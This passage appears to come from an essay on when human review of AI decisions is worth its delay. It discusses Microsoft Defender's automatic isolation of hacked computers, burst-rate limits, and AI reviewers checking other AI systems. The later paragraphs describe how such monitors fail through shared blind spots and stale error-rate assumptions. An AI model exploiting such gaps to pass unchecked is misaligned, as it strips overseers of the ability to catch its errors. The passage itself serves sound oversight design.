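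There is little detailed guidance on such cases. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, reviewed 33 papers and found that most paid little attention to urgency. The uses they list from those papers do not include ambulance dispatch. They note that urgency might justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, while high stakes might require stricter ones. For a dispatch system, one way to reconcile the two is to apply strict standards when approving the rule and allow quick action under it. Lim and colleagues also argue that pressure and uncertainty can limit emergency staff's accountability for their decisions.

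### Disconnecting a hacked computer

Cyberattacks can leave even less time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average time criminals took to move from the first computer they broke into to others fell to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A person with a short queue could review an average attack in time, but not the fastest ones.

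Some companies already let software respond by itself. During an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, Microsoft's Defender software disconnected an infected computer from the network without waiting for a person, according to Microsoft. Defender decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds after detecting the attack and completed the isolation 26 seconds later. QNET's security staff took over after the computer was cut off.

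The 128 seconds are counted from the first detection. A user had opened the malicious file earlier, sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had much longer than two minutes. The account also comes from the vendor and describes one success, so it doesn't show how often the software disconnects a computer doing legitimate work.

The design relies mainly on a pre-approved rule. Isolation covers only the affected device, ends automatically after a set time and leaves an audit log, and staff can release the device at any time. Microsoft also tests its detectors in an audit mode before broad release and introduces them gradually. Customers can exclude devices from automatic action, but Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection.

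Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its containment actions at 99 percent or higher, so at most about 1 in 100 is a mistake. At that error rate, the narrow check would correct 3 of the 10 mistakes in 1,000 isolations but wrongly block about 10 correct isolations, so it would create more errors than it fixed even if it caused no delay. An employee who loses network access for an hour also usually suffers less than a company whose data criminals encrypt. Prior review would therefore probably do more harm than good here. But precision does not count the attacks that the software misses, so people still need to look for those.

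The answer would change for a server that displays patients' vital signs across a hospital, because disconnecting it could endanger patients within minutes. Ghanem would require a person to approve the isolation of an important machine unless the organization had tested automatic restoration. A hospital could therefore reasonably ignore Microsoft's general advice and exclude such a server from automatic isolation, as long as someone on duty could respond to an attack on it.

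Microsoft Defender's predictive shielding feature can also restrict accounts and devices that an attacker seems likely to target next. This gives analysts more time to investigate, but it can affect people whose accounts nobody has broken into. Because the evidence for restricting these accounts is weaker than it is for an infected computer, the restrictions should be milder and expire sooner.

### Where the comparison with triage breaks down

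Triage committees worked much more slowly than some AI systems do. Even California's 30-minute target for reviewing ventilator withdrawals is longer than the average breakout time in 2025, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. A 30-minute review may suit a recommendation about an intensive care bed, but in a fast cyberattack the system would have to act before anyone could hear even a narrow appeal. People can challenge the rule for isolating computers beforehand or ask for a computer to be reconnected afterwards.

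The narrow check may also work less well on a learned model's recommendation than on a SOFA score, because nobody can recalculate the recommendation by hand. If the check corrected 10 percent of errors instead of 30, and still overturned 1 percent of right answers, it would help only if the AI system were wrong more than about 9 percent of the time. The 3 percent threshold is probably too low for systems whose reasoning nobody can check quickly.

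Committees also considered patients one at a time, while an AI system can produce many recommendations at once. The queueing example assumes that cases arrive independently. If 30 arrive together after a bus crash or a software update, a team that takes four minutes per case will need two hours to decide them all, even if the daily average is only 10 an hour. A hospital should therefore plan reviewer staffing for bursts as well as for the average.

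A more serious difference is that an AI system can repeat one error everywhere at once. The Washington teams judged separately, so one team's mistake did not automatically spread to the others. A flaw in a written triage rule could spread as widely as a flaw in software, but staff would have applied the rule one patient at a time, with some chance to notice the problem. A faulty software update could change thousands of recommendations within minutes.

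The test for prior review misses this because it adds up the harm from each case as if the cases were separate. Disconnecting all of a hospital's computers would be a disaster, even though disconnecting any one of them is only an inconvenience. A pre-approved rule should therefore limit how many actions the system can take in a given time. If Defender normally isolates two computers a day and suddenly flags 50 for isolation, a person should decide whether the cause is a huge attack or a faulty detector. The hospital would have to accept that this pause could help a real attacker.

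Someone also needs to watch for patterns across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers examine the system's overall behavior and can retrain or redesign it. A doctor who sees one odd recommendation may reasonably attribute it to an unusual patient, while someone who sees the same oddity in 40 hospitals would suspect the software.

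A second AI system could review recommendations much faster than people can. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers that checked AI-written drafts. They were told that each lookup would take three minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours, so checking all nine items was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5 percent. In 96 percent of reviews, they checked either all nine items or none, and they switched from none to all somewhere between error rates of 2 and 5 percent. This is close to the best policy, but only if the reviewer is told the right error rate. If the first system gets worse and nobody updates that rate, the reviewer may go on checking nothing.

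The two systems may also share blind spots. Suppose the first is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the second, which reviews it, misses 20 percent of errors in general. If their failures were independent, 1 percent of all recommendations would be wrong and pass review. If the second missed 60 percent of the first's errors because developers had trained both on similar data, the figure would be 3 percent. Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap as a ratio, which would be 3 here, and measuring it again whenever either model changes.

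Using different models helps somewhat. Ghanem describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But he also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A hospital should therefore test whether a proposed reviewer, human or machine, catches the errors this system makes.

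In other respects, an AI system is easier to oversee than a committee. Washington's researchers could test their teams on only 38 patients, but a hospital could run an AI system on thousands of past cases before using it. After a mistake, the developer can rerun the same version with one fact changed to see what caused the error. This wouldn't work with a committee, because its members would remember the case and how it ended. The developer can also correct the error in every hospital at once. A faulty correction would spread just as quickly, so someone should test each one on past cases before it goes out.
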